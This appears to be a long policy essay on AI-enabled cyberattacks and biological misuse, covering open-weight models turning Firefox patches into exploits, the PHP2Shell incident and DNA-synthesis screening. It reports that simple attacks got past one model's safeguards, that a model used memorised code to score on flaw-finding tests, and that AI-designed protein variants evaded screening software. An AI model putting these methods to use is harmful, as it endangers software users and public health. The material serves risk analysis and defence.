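Releasing a fix also creates a danger, because the changed code can show an attacker where the flaw was. Attackers have long exploited this, but it used to take scarce expertise. Mythos Preview greatly reduced the need for that expertise. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that the model built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox security patches, and eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Keeping source code secret therefore provides only limited protection.

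In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could do something similar during the patch gap. Open-source projects are particularly exposed because a fix can appear in their public code before the new version reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model, GLM-5.3, had up to 48 hours for each Firefox version and was given only information that was public when that version came out.

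It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, it built a web page that could read files from the computer of anyone who merely opened it. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and computing cost about $1,000 per version. Firefox has around 200 million users, so an attacker could spread that cost over many victims.

The whole project was much more expensive, as the researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including early experiments and building a realistic offline test environment. They meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but few such hackers could afford or carry out that preparation. However, a criminal group that had already done the work could reuse it and pay only about $1,000 for each new version. The group would still have to lure people to its page and use what it stole.

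Six successes out of six may also overstate how easy later versions would be to attack. For the most recent versions, a published fix wasn't enough to produce a working attack, because Firefox's other protections still blocked it. The model got past them using a separate, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported this flaw to Mozilla and expect its 27 October patch to make similar attacks harder. However, a model that can find such a flaw itself is more dangerous than one that can only work from published fixes.

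Attempts on Google Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on them too. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Still, the same model repeatedly broke another major browser on a comparable budget, so the way a program is built and updated seems to affect how well it resists attack.

No model provider, including Z.ai, refused the requests or blocked the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but a criminal could say the same. Hosting companies control the computers on which the model runs, so they could in principle detect such misuse, but none did in this case. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

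### Shortening the patch gap

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which is fast for software but slow compared with the 12 to 48 hours an attacker might need to turn a public fix into an attack. Suppose fixes become public evenly through the week and each goes out in the next release. An attacker who needs 48 hours would finish before the release for 71% of the fixes, and one who needs 12 hours would do so for 93%. With daily releases, the slower attacker would always be too late, and the faster one would succeed for half of the fixes. These figures leave out the time users take to install updates, so the real risk is higher.

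Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. This may be the most effective change for open-source programs, because it could close most of the gap without requiring more frequent releases. But fewer people can check a private fix, and volunteers who normally work in public need somewhere private to discuss it. The researchers also suggest moving fixes from test versions to the main release more quickly, and not patching several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

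Releasing updates faster raises the risk of mistakes. People whose computers stop working after an update may switch off automatic updates and stay vulnerable to every later flaw. AI can reduce this risk by running more tests before each release. Even so, frequent updates mostly suit programs like browsers, which update themselves on computers that can restart at any time.

### Writing software with fewer flaws

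Developers can also reduce the number of flaws in their software. Many of the worst flaws in C programs let an attacker read or change parts of the computer's memory that should be out of reach. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust and Java, prevent most of these errors automatically. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, switching to one of these languages makes N smaller, which helps whether or not defenders have a better model than attackers.

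How much memory-safe languages help depends on the program. *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs* found that memory errors caused a minority of that system's security bugs, less than half the proportion that Microsoft and Mozilla had reported for their own software. The analysis is small and informal, as its author admits. Memory-safe programs also still have flaws. In DARPA's contest, two-thirds of the real flaws that the AI systems found were in programs written in Java, a memory-safe language, even though the organisers had chosen more C programs. A Java program can still run a malicious command or hand over the wrong file if its programmer forgot a check.

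Old code is a bigger obstacle. Ozment and Schechter found that at least 61% of the code in OpenBSD was unchanged after seven and a half years, and that 62% of the reported flaws had been there from the start. A project that uses a memory-safe language only for new code would leave most of those flaws in place. AI could make translating old programs much less work, though a translation can introduce new errors. Translation could sensibly start with the parts that handle data from strangers, such as code that opens images or reads network messages.

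In formal verification, developers write down exactly what a program must do, or must never do, and then prove mathematically that the code complies. This goes further than testing because the proof covers every possible input, not only the cases that somebody tries. Specialists have verified a small operating-system core called seL4 this way, but it took them years, and most software is much larger and changes constantly.

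AI may reduce that cost by writing the proofs. It is better suited to this than to writing ordinary patches, because a simple program can check a finished proof step by step. Maintainers would not have to trust the model or read the whole proof, which would remove some of the work that now overwhelms volunteers. People would still have to agree on what to prove. If they forget to require that one patient cannot see another's records, even a perfect proof will not rule out that flaw. For most programs, nobody has written such requirements down, so verification is likely to begin with small components that many programs rely on, such as those that encrypt data or isolate untrusted code.

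## What happened after an open-weight model approached Claude Mythos Preview

The release of GLM-5.3 was the first chance to test the warnings about what would happen once anyone could download a model like Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and published the full weights about two weeks later. In October, a series of serious software flaws became public, and hackers used two of them to break into servers. Some people began to speak of "Black October". It is much less clear that GLM-5.3, or any other open-weight model, caused the trouble.

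### How close GLM-5.3 came

By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was level with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at finding flaws and well behind it at exploiting them. Baptista and Chen report scores of 84.5% and 83.8% on CyberGym. On ExploitBench, which tests exploit-building on Chrome's web engine, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 78.0%. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. Nobody had independently verified these results.

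On 17 September CAISI, the US government's testing body, published its own assessment of GLM-5.3, calling it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, according to The Straits Times.

Anthropic published its comparison with the older Mythos Preview on 29 September. The gap, 50 complete exploits against 56 in 410 attempts, could easily be due to chance. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by ten or more exploits about a third of the time. Z.ai's 54.4% is probably so much higher than Anthropic's 12% because ExploitBench gives partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits.

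On a second, internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of 100 randomly selected tasks, according to Kumari, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on the computer of someone who opened a malicious web page. It also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers.

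Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues write, and the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it helps that CAISI, which sells no models, also rated GLM-5.3's hacking skills highly. (CAISI belongs to a government that treats Chinese AI as a rival, so it isn't wholly disinterested either.)

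The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on something closer to a real attack. In its 13 scenarios, based on real incidents, a model has to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depend on one another, and recover from failures. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks and completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at building one kind of exploit, but it seems to have been far behind the best closed models of the autumn at running a whole attack.

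Irregular also found a reason to distrust some tests of flaw-finding. It had planted flaws in open-source code, and GLM-5.3 had often memorised the original code during training. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes as support for a flaw the model had already found. This would be little help to an attacker looking for an unknown flaw, because there is no clean version to memorise. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memorisation doesn't necessarily give GLM-5.3 an advantage in comparisons with them.

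A later test avoided this problem by using web applications built for the purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes results that the Israeli company A Security released on 23 November. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model, found 93% of the planted flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. None of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI did better.

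DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per confirmed finding, against $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models, although these figures leave out much of the cost of a full scan. The test covered fairly ordinary websites, and every model worked inside A Security's system from the same list of leads, so the results don't show how well the models would attack something like Chrome. But many real targets are ordinary websites, and for those an attacker might give up very little by choosing an open-weight model.

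### Closed models helped find the PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. Each had a severity score of 9.2 out of 10.

The security company Calif found the first of the flaws in August, while auditing PHP's code with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI paid for the audit through Patch the Planet, its scheme for open-source software. *PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's security team Wiz found the flaws independently some weeks later. Wiz also used GPT-5.6 Sol, together with Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon and a tool called Wiz Atlas.

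Two teams that had used one of the same models found the same flaws within weeks of each other, which suggests that an attacker could have found them too. Calif says it used only generally available models and no special tooling, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. So an attacker would not have needed Mythos Preview, and might not have needed an open-weight model either, though anyone using GPT-5.6 Sol to find the flaws would have had to get past OpenAI's safeguards.

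The underlying weakness was old. When a PHP process runs out of memory, it stops what it is doing and jumps to another part of the program. If it was halfway through building a piece of data, the cleanup code that runs later treats that data as complete. An attacker can exploit this mistake to run commands by sending a web request with carefully chosen content.

PHP's maintainers had known about the issue for two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. They did not see it as urgent at first, and they debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. The AI-assisted audits seem to have helped more by showing how dangerous the weakness was than by finding it.

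### The leak before the fix

The maintainers had planned to publish the fixes on 22 October, but on 17 October Amazon's honeypots recorded an attempt to use the flaws. Honeypots are decoy servers that attract attackers so that researchers can watch them. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws.

By 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers were circulating online. Lebanon24's *احذروا.. ثغرات خطيرة تهدد مستخدمي الانترنت!*, citing the security news site BleepingComputer, reports that protective advice meant for some providers of critical infrastructure was circulating too. People also posted supposed exploits, though PHP's security team said none of them worked. The team told administrators to prepare and released the fixes a day early, according to the timeline in Hacktron's *PHP2Shell*.

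Warning large providers in advance lets them protect many customers on the first day, but each recipient is another possible source of a leak. In this case, defenders lost only one day of their planned schedule to the leak, but administrators still heard alarming news before they had a fix to install.

CERT-EU, the European Union's cyber agency, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take systems offline. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports that some European government and education bodies shut their websites before anyone had confirmed a break-in. The flaws did harm by causing these closures, although a count of successful attacks would not include them.

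On 23 October, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a rule for detecting attacks. Three days later, it added both flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are known to be using and gave federal agencies until 29 October to protect their systems.

### Millions of attempts, few confirmed break-ins

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, recorded thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaw in the ten hours before the announcement. The number reached tens of thousands within an hour after the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two. By 22 October it was in the millions, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*, but no security company had yet confirmed a success. Most of the activity was scanning and attempts to install malicious software. Because one person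 with a script can try a huge number of servers, these counts reflect interest in the flaw more than damage from it.

PHP2Shell was also hard to use because an attacker needs to know the exact version of PHP, and because modern servers place programs at random positions in memory, which makes attacks hard to aim. But researchers at VulnCheck soon built an exploit that combined the two flaws to get around this randomisation.

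The first solid proof that attackers could do something similar came on 24 October. Adel Karimi, who leads attack detection at the AI company Perplexity, saw intruders run commands 35 times on three of his decoy servers. Clubic's *PHP2Shell* describes how the intruders made PHP run out of memory, obtained about 800 kilobytes of its internal data, and used this to work out where to aim the next request. Karimi had set up the decoys to be easy targets, so his result shows that the method works, but not how often it would work on an ordinary server.

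The security company Dream then described a campaign against real organisations that began on 23 October, two days after the fix. The attackers scanned about 19,000 firewalls and picked out 240 that looked vulnerable. They broke into 24 of these and one internal management server, across the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. To gain full control, they combined PHP2Shell with Fragnesia, a flaw in the Linux operating system that had been public since May. Getting from first contact to lasting control took less than 15 minutes.

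The attackers stole an account password and a list of users from one organisation affiliated with the US government, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems*. Dream suspects a Chinese connection but has not named a group. In Cybernews's *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*, Dream's head of cyber research said that only about 10% of attempts succeeded, even on a device whose memory positions attackers could calculate in advance.

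Dream is a single company that sells security products. CISA's listing independently confirms that attackers were using the flaws, but it does not include the number of victims. Palo Alto Networks retracted its claim that hackers had breached a European government through PHP2Shell, because its researchers could not confirm how the intruders had got in. The number of compromised systems is probably higher than 25, since Dream studied only one campaign, but nobody has published a reliable total.

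### Why so many servers stayed vulnerable

About a week after the fix, the security company Censys counted 11.2 million PHP services with a safe version and 32.5 million without one. The count covers only services that reveal their version, and at least 60 million more do not. The figure for vulnerable services is somewhat too high, because some Linux distributions add a security fix without changing the version number. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that administrators updated roughly 4.3 million services on each of 22 and 23 October, after which the pace fell sharply.

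Much of the delay came from the difficulty of updating old software rather than from administrators ignoring the news. When the flaws became public, 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the maintainers no longer supported. The PHP Foundation published source code fixes for some of these versions, but a site's owner or supplier still had to build and install them. It published no fixes for versions older than 7.4. Moving an old website to a current version can mean rewriting parts of the site.

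OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak for defenders with few resources. Such tools could help with some of that rewriting, but a small organisation with an abandoned website mostly needs someone to take responsibility for the site.

### Which attacks used open-weight AI

The October events are often lumped together, although they are of quite different kinds.

| | What the public evidence showed | Link to open-weight AI |
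|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Two critical flaws in PHP, among a wave of others | The teams credited with finding the PHP flaws used closed models |
| Attacks attempted | Millions against PHP2Shell by 22 October | Unknown, because a count of requests does not identify the tools behind them |
| Systems compromised | 25 servers in Dream's report, and Karimi's three decoys | Possible in Dream's case |
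| Attacks attributed to open-weight AI | CrowdStrike's report on a DeepSeek model | Direct, though the model was not GLM-5.3 |

In Dream's case, the researchers recovered Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, from the attackers' own environment, along with attack software configured to use DeepSeek and Kimi. The developers of DeepSeek and Kimi publish open-weight models but also sell online access to them, so the attackers may never have downloaded any weights. Dream also did not establish what the AI had done. It might have written the exploit, tidied up scripts, or contributed almost nothing. If Claude Code did the important work, the case would show hackers misusing a closed model.

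CrowdStrike found that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. This is evidence that open-weight models already play a part in real attacks, but it doesn't show what GLM-5.3 added or whether the same hackers would have failed without AI.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been manageable?

In April, several people had warned of serious harm if a model like Mythos Preview spread. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained it. Anthropic wrote that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected attackers to gain zero-day exploits for nearly all software, and chaos to follow. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open-weight models with such skills.

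Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI in the newsletter *Interconnects*, disagreed. Shortly before the October disclosures, he argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold Mythos Preview set and that its weights had been public for more than a month, yet little seemed to have changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more break-ins, but thought existing trouble would accelerate without a sudden jump in risk. He also pointed out that those who predicted crippling attacks on infrastructure had made a claim that could be proved wrong.

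Lambert (2026) partly changed his mind after PHP2Shell. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, he says he largely stands by his argument but is "nervous about it", and notes that he is not a cybersecurity expert. He expects an expensive and difficult change in how the industry maintains software, and now doubts that "fine" was the right word for it. He also gives more credit to people in AI safety who predicted a period of instability without calling it a catastrophe.

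But he still sees a large difference between technology companies working hard to keep people safe and public infrastructure failing. He notes of Epoch AI's Firefox exploit that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. He reads reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system was working.

The main weakness in his argument is that it uses the August release of GLM-5.3 to judge what an April release of Mythos Preview would have done. Defenders had nearly five months of restricted access to Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and they used that time to find thousands of flaws. An April release would have given attackers the model while those flaws were still unfixed. The harm since August therefore probably understates the harm an April release would have done, but how much depends on how many of the fixes reached users in time.

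PHP2Shell is a reason to doubt that April would have gone smoothly. Both flaws were already in PHP, and Calif had not yet found the first. Attackers with Mythos Preview might have found both and used them quietly for months against servers whose owners had no warning. Nobody seems to have tested whether Mythos Preview would have found them, and the 10% success rate in Dream's case suggests that even a secret exploit would often have failed. Still, that would have been roughly the situation Mowshowitz feared, in one very widely used program.

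GLM-5.3 may also have been less useful to attackers than Mythos Preview. It matched the older model on the Chrome test, but that test covers one step of an attack on one program. If Mythos Preview was better at other steps or against other programs, GLM-5.3's modest effects would be weaker evidence of what a leak of Mythos Preview would have done.

Attackers also need time. The PHP disclosures came less than two months after GLM-5.3's weights were published. A criminal group first has to set up the model, build software around it and choose targets, and a government's hackers may save a good exploit for an important occasion. A quiet September could mean that the model made little difference or that attackers were still preparing.

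Some attacks would also go unseen. Victims may not know that someone has broken in, and many that do know keep quiet. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own computers leaves no record with Z.ai or a hosting company, so investigators may find signs of AI only if they recover the attacker's files, as Dream did. This under-reporting makes open-weight models look safer than they are. But reports can also exaggerate the danger, because security companies gain attention from alarming claims and an AI tool on a hacker's computer can make a conventional attack sound new.

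The rise in disclosures can't settle the argument either, because more flaws become public both when attackers start using them and when defenders search harder. The PHP flaws mostly fit the second explanation, since security researchers found them and PHP's maintainers had a fix almost ready before the leak. Counts of disclosed flaws would have risen in 2026 even if no attacker had used AI.

The events of the autumn are evidence against the most dramatic prediction, that public access to a model of roughly this ability would quickly cripple essential services. Infrastructure did not collapse in the first two months, even though PHP2Shell, with millions of exposed servers, gave attackers an unusually good opportunity. Two months of evidence cannot refute Anthropic's open-ended statement that the fallout "could be severe". Nor does it refute Wiblin, who was talking about a model that no criminal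 is known to have obtained.

More modest official warnings have held up better. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats, as Uren (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The two days between PHP's fix and Dream's first recorded attacks are consistent with the warning about speed. But skilled hackers could sometimes move that fast before they had AI, and it is impossible to say how much time a model saved these attackers without knowing how they built their exploit.

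## Biological misuse: screening materials, detecting outbreaks and treating disease

Administrators updated more than eight million services in the two days after PHP's maintainers released their fix. No health service can protect people that quickly. A vaccine has to pass trials and be manufactured, and then somebody has to give it to each person. Meanwhile, a pathogen that spreads between people can keep doing harm without further work by the attacker.

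But the attacker's job is harder too. A hacker with a working exploit can try it on a thousand servers in an afternoon and see immediately which attempts succeeded. Someone trying to make a pathogen needs materials, equipment and practice, and may wait weeks to learn that an experiment has failed.

Defenders have several chances to intervene in a biological attack, because the attacker has to learn what to do, obtain biological material and carry out the laboratory work. If the attacker completes all three steps, health authorities can still detect the outbreak, slow its spread, and vaccinate or treat people. Open-weight models mainly make the first step easier. Filtering their training data can only partly reverse this, because much of the knowledge is also in the scientific literature.

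Multiplying the chances of getting past each barrier gives a rough idea of what this means:

chance of success = knowledge × materials × laboratory work

If an attempt must pass three steps, with invented chances of 20%, 50% and 10%, it succeeds 1% of the time. If a freely available model raises the first chance to 80%, the overall chance rises to 4%, and halving the other two brings it back to 1%. In practice, a model could raise more than one of these chances, because one that explains biology well may also help with the laboratory work.

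### Can a chatbot teach laboratory skills?

Many biologists doubt that a novice could follow written instructions successfully. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by making many mistakes under somebody experienced. Students may need more than 50 attempts just to move small amounts of liquid accurately. Published protocols have existed for decades, so on this view a model that finds them faster doesn't remove the main obstacle, which is a lack of hands-on skill.

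*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had the internet and leading language models of mid-2025 without safety classifiers, while the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

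Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the trial's main measure. The AI group was therefore 0.79 times as likely to finish (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Because only nine people finished, the trial can't rule out that the models cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it.

People with AI did slightly better on other measures. They got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

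Models look much more useful when the work stays on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate on such tasks than novices with only the internet. But people don't make full use of what a model can do. On a virology test where experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28% and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

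Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so lack of practical skill was not the only reason people failed. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these errors. Better advice may still not be enough for a novice to succeed, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models.

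Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, warn biosecurity specialists against relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience. They work at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks from AI, as do several of the researchers who reanalysed the trial. Their warning seems sensible even if the danger is smaller than they think. Open-weight models usually lag by four to eight months, so they had probably caught up with the trial's models by the spring of 2026, and anyone can now download better ones.

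Governments can regulate mainly the laboratories they fund. According to the head of the National Institutes of Health in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), a US policy of July 2026 makes researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk research. The policy does little about somebody working alone. Checks on customers of contract research companies and automated laboratories may do more, because these businesses sell the skill that a novice lacks.

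### How suppliers check orders for DNA

Most laboratories buy custom DNA from specialist suppliers. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the effort to screen these orders to 2002, when researchers built poliovirus from chemically made DNA. By the mid-2000s, private organisations had written screening software that suppliers could choose to use.

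Screening software compares each sequence a customer orders with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Vaccine researchers need such sequences too, so a match does not prove bad intent. The supplier also checks who the customer is, then fills, delays or refuses the order. Under guidance from the US health department, described in ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, suppliers should verify every recipient of a sequence of concern, including the end user, and everyone involved should keep records of transfers.

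There seems to be no reliable count of how many suppliers screen. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen, has claimed to represent about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This figure comes from the industry itself and measures production, so many small suppliers could still be outside the group. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that many major companies screen voluntarily but not all suppliers do, and that China has about 34% of the world's suppliers.

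In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of the biosecurity non-profit Sentinel Bio set a target for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

If 80% of suppliers screened orders and each caught 90% of the dangerous ones, screening would stop 72% of attackers who chose a supplier at random, but far fewer of those who knew which suppliers didn't screen. Monrad and colleagues therefore want public rules and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers are lax.

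Reporting suspicious orders also helps. An attacker whose order is flagged could try another supplier, but if the first supplier reports the order, the police might hear of it before the second attempt succeeds. If an attacker tried three randomly chosen suppliers, at least one would flag the order about 98% of the time, assuming their checks failed independently.

### What the law requires in late 2026

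On 5 November 2026 the White House issued NSTM-6, a national policy that makes screening a condition of federal research money. Anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the duties. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that wants Congress to cover every supplier.)

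Certified suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, using software that the US standards agency NIST has verified. The 2024 framework had suppliers screen in 200-nucleotide windows, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, although it already planned changes for October 2026. Suppliers must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

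The policy also covers new benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory. They must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. But the policy doesn't cover machines already in use, and thousands of laboratories don't replace their equipment every year. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) that the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy these machines back or offer trade-ins.

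Two other experts quoted there welcome the policy with reservations. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries that somebody could split a purchase among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole order. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have enough money to do its work in the short time allowed.

The largest gap is that private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from any supplier. A supplier with federally funded customers may decide to screen all its customers, but NTI notes that one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules. By mid-November, Congress had passed neither this bill nor a similar one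 in the House.

The proposal has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for compulsory screening in June, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies had little to lose by signing, since the burden would fall mainly on DNA suppliers. The manufacturers' support means more, though those that already screen would gain if the law made their cheaper rivals screen too.

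Britain asked suppliers to screen orders and customers in guidance published in October 2024, but did not require them to. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed binding duties as part of its Biotech Act. These cannot apply until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a final text and it takes effect.

In the meantime, American rules may lead foreign companies to adopt screening to keep access to the US market, as Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. This is plausible for companies that export, but less so for those that sell only at home.

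### When AI-designed proteins passed the screening

Since screening relies on known dangerous sequences, AI that redesigns proteins could weaken it. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. According to heise online's *Study*, they used openly available AI to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins on a computer and submitted them to four commercial screening systems, where thousands passed.

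The researchers worked with screening companies to improve the software, and the companies distributed the fixes before the paper appeared. The updated systems still missed about 3% of the variants that seemed most likely to work like the originals. Nobody made the proteins, so the test doesn't show how many would have been dangerous.

Screening was quicker to improve than most biological defences. A few companies supply much of the screening software, and once they update it, every later order to a supplier using it gets the better check, without customers having to install anything. But the software needs constant maintenance. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* argues that somebody has to fund regular updates, test them and make sure suppliers use them.

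Monrad and colleagues report that suppliers can no longer rely on screening only gene-length sequences, because there are new ways of assembling genomes. They also report that AI agents may make many current procedures inadequate. They are working on improvements, but admit that screening could become less reliable than they had hoped.

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have addressed one weakness in screening with an algorithm that assesses a DNA order as a whole instead of piece by piece. It detected every disguised sequence in their own test data without a false alarm, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*, but it may not do as well on millions of real orders. Proteins with no known dangerous relative could be even harder to detect, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre calls predicting them a significant future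 challenge.

### Finding an outbreak early

If prevention fails, the first task is to notice that people are getting ill from something unusual. The main defences after that differ greatly in how soon they could help.

| Defence | Readiness | Cost | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wastewater tests for known pathogens | Routine in many countries | Low per person, because one sample covers a whole community | Days for a result, months to add many new sites |
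| Metagenomic monitoring | Mostly pilot programmes | Rises with the amount of sequencing | Days to weeks for a result, years for national coverage |
| Air filters and ventilation | On sale | Often a few hundred dollars for a portable filter, much more for new ventilation | Days for a filter, years for most buildings |
| Germicidal ultraviolet lamps | On sale, with fewer tests of the newest type in real buildings | Hundreds to thousands of dollars per lamp | Weeks for one building, years for wide use |
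| New vaccines | Proven for some diseases, uncertain for others | Billions of dollars | Under 11 months for the first COVID-19 vaccines, with a target of 100 days |

Infected people often shed traces of a virus before they see a doctor, and some never see one. Wastewater monitoring detects those traces. In 2022 British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in London's sewage. Health officials offered an extra vaccine dose to children aged one to nine across the city, and Britain recorded no case of paralysis from the outbreak. The US wastewater system cost roughly $125 million a year in 2025, or under 40 cents per resident.

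Ordinary wastewater tests check for particular pathogens, so they could miss a new or heavily altered one. In metagenomic monitoring, a laboratory reads a large sample of all the genetic material present and looks for anything suspicious. This takes a lot of sequencing because most of the material comes from bacteria and other harmless sources. If one fragment in ten million belongs to the pathogen and analysts need 100 of them to be confident, the laboratory has to read a billion fragments. At a hypothetical price of $1,000 per billion fragments, daily samples from 50 sites would cost about $18 million a year for the sequencing alone.

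Reading more fragments reveals a smaller outbreak. If infections double every d days, reading k times as many fragments finds the outbreak earlier by about:

time gained = d × log₂(k)

If an outbreak doubles every four days, ten times as much sequencing would detect it about 13 days earlier, but would raise the cost in the example to $182 million. The formula relies on the pathogen's share of the sewage rising in line with infections and on analysts recognising the pathogen, which is difficult if they have never seen it before.

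AI could help with that last problem. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* mentions a model that, according to its developer, Radical Numerics, can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. This could be useful in a field hospital if independent tests confirm the claim. But thirteen days' warning helps only if officials have a plan and the money to act on it.

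### Protecting people before there is a vaccine

Many of the pathogens that could cause a pandemic spread through the air, and cleaner air works against them without anyone knowing which one is present. The Wells–Riley equation, a standard model of airborne infection, shows why:

P = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q)

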